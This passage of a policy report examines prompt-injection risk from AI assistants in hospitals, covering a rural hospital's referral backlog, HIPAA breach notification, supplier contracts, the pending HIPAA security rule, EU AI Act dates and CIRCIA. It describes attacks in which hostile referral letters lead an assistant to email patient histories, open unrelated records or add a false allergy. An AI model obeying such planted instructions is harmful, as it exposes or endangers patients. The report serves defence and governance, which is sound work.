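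These arguments mostly concern different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Note-taking passes the worst-case test fairly easily, but changing drug orders and running pumps fail it. A hospital can therefore get much of the benefit while refusing the most dangerous connections. The main disagreement is over tasks like referrals, where an attack could delay a cancer diagnosis, but so could a backlog of unread letters.

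### A small rural hospital

A hypothetical hospital has one referral clerk and two IT staff, and is 90 minutes from the next emergency department. It receives 40 referral letters a day, and each takes the clerk 12 minutes. That is eight hours' work, but the clerk works seven and a half, so the backlog grows by two or three letters a day. After 250 working days, 625 letters are waiting, and a new one will go unread for more than three weeks.

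The redesigned assistant would solve this. If a tenth of the letters still needed the full 12 minutes and the rest took 3 minutes each, the day's letters would take 2.6 hours. The clerk could then spend 5 minutes comparing each of the 36 quicker letters with its summary and still finish within six hours. This check would catch many omissions.

The same hospital is badly placed to defend itself. The six agencies recommend continuous monitoring, adversarial testing and a practised plan for dealing with a compromised agent, but that is a lot of work for two people who also handle routine IT support. An outage could also do more harm here than in a city, because ambulances would have further to go.

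The rural hospital would use the assistant to clear a backlog and would keep its current clerk, who could still handle 37 of the 40 daily letters by hand if the assistant failed. This gives the hospital an advantage over a large office that cut its clerks from eight to two and would struggle without its assistant.

This hospital should probably use the narrow assistant and reject the original one, which could read every record and email anyone. The hospital could share testing and monitoring with neighbouring hospitals or buy them from a larger one, but a single mistake by the shared team could then expose every hospital in the group.

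### Who answers when an assistant is deceived

The attacker is to blame, but the hospital may never identify them. Responsibility then falls on some combination of the hospital, the company that sold the assistant and the model's developer.

In the United States, the main privacy law for medical data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Suppose a hostile letter makes an assistant email patients' histories to a stranger. According to *Breach Notification*, a guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA makes the hospital ultimately responsible for ensuring that those patients are told, even if the breach happened at its supplier. The supplier must tell the hospital, and each must act without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

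If the supplier and the hospital each took the full 60 days, a patient could wait 120 days after the supplier found out. The wait may be shorter where the law treats the supplier as acting for the hospital, because the hospital's 60 days then start when the supplier finds out.

The model developer's duties under HIPAA depend on whether it handles patients' records. If the developer runs the model and receives records on the supplier's behalf, it will generally have HIPAA duties of its own. If the hospital downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never receives the records, so HIPAA gives it no duty to those patients, even if the model is unusually easy to manipulate.

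HIPAA duties can also apply to organisations that don't treat patients. In June 2026, HHS announced a settlement with the health plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer, after a ransomware investigation (HHS, 2026).

These duties don't determine who compensates a patient. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue, so compensation depends on other laws, such as those on negligence. In 2009, Congress required HHS to write a rule within three years for sharing HIPAA penalties with the people harmed. HHS now expects to propose one in November 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

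The law covers altered records even less clearly. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines a breach in terms of acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing health information. If a planted instruction adds a false allergy to a record, the hospital could argue that nobody obtained any information, so the notification rule doesn't apply, even though the patient may be in more danger than one whose address leaked.

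### What the contract should cover

A contract can settle some of this in advance. CISA and its partners advise operators of critical infrastructure to get suppliers to explain their AI features and disclose where the models run. Suppliers should also tell customers when they discover the AI can give improper advice, and let them switch AI features off. A hospital could put the same terms in its contracts.

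For the referral assistant, the hospital should also ask for notice of a suspected attack within a day or two, warning before the supplier changes the model, and access to logs that connect each action to the text that preceded it. Without those logs, the hospital and supplier could each blame the other and neither could prove its case. The contract should state who pays for the investigation and for notifying patients. A small hospital may have little bargaining power, which is another reason to buy jointly.

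A contract can't protect people outside it. Services Australia had no agreement with OpenAI covering the agent that entered its Medicare website.

### HIPAA's delayed security rule

HIPAA's Security Rule, which sets out how organisations must protect electronic health data, has not changed since 2013. HHS proposed a major update in January 2025. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list what it would require, including:

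- encryption and multi-factor authentication, under stricter rules than today's
- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, at least once a year
- written confirmation every year that suppliers have certain safeguards in place

The map could make hospitals record their AI connectors, and a good penetration test might include letters with planted instructions. But encryption and stronger logins would not stop an assistant with valid credentials from following such instructions.

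The update is not yet law. HHS has moved its target for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and now lists it as a long-term action. The 2024 attack on Change Healthcare has increased the pressure to finish the rule, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026). However, Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals.

In November 2026, makers of medical record software were still asking for changes to the proposed HIPAA security rule. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposal refers to authoritative standards without naming any. The association wants HHS to name an existing set of healthcare security practices, but the main documents in that set date from 2023, before most hospitals had considered using AI agents.

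HHS did finish a different HIPAA rule that month, but it changes the Privacy Rule and leaves the security proposal pending. Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, reports that the new rule will help patients get their records faster.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Act divides these duties between providers, which develop a system, and deployers, which use it. A hospital that buys an assistant would normally be a deployer.

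An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

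AI that acts as a safety component in a town's water supply would fall under the 2027 date. The referral assistant is harder to classify because the Act lists systems that triage emergency patients, while a referral office mostly sorts non-emergency patients. A note-taking tool would usually fall outside the high-risk category, unless another function made it a medical device. The EU's data protection law already applies to patient records, and the postponement doesn't suspend it.

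### When nobody can prove a theft

American law is least clear when a hospital finds signs of a prompt injection but no proof that data left. HIPAA presumes that any impermissible use or disclosure of patient data is a breach. To avoid notifying patients, the hospital has to show a low probability that the data were compromised. It must consider what the data were, who may have received them, whether anyone actually obtained or viewed them, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk.

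The presumption applies only if an impermissible use or disclosure took place, which can be hard to decide:

| What the hospital finds | Whether it must notify patients |
|---|---|
| A hostile letter that the assistant ignored | No, because nobody misused any data |
| A flaw that researchers reported, with no sign that anyone exploited it | Apparently not, because a flaw alone is neither a use nor a disclosure |
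| 40 unrelated records opened after the assistant read a hostile letter, with no log of outgoing traffic | Probably, unless the hospital can show a low probability of compromise |
| The same 40 records, with complete logs showing that nothing left | Perhaps not, though the hospital must document its reasoning |

When HHS faced a similar question about ransomware that locks data without any evidence of theft, it restated the presumption, according to *When do covered entities need to report ransomware incidents to HHS* (2016). This gives some guidance on the third case, but it doesn't settle whether an assistant "uses" a record in HIPAA's sense when it opens the record on a stranger's instructions.

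Good logs help a hospital under the rule once it knows about an attack, because they may be the only way to show that no data left its systems. But a hospital with poor logs may never discover the attack, and so never have to report it. The rule also doesn't ensure that other hospitals using the same product learn about a flaw in it, because a supplier only has to notify the customers whose data it exposed.

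The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) may fill part of this gap, because it will require certain organisations to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that the rule's scope was still open, so a small hospital couldn't yet be sure whether it would have to report.
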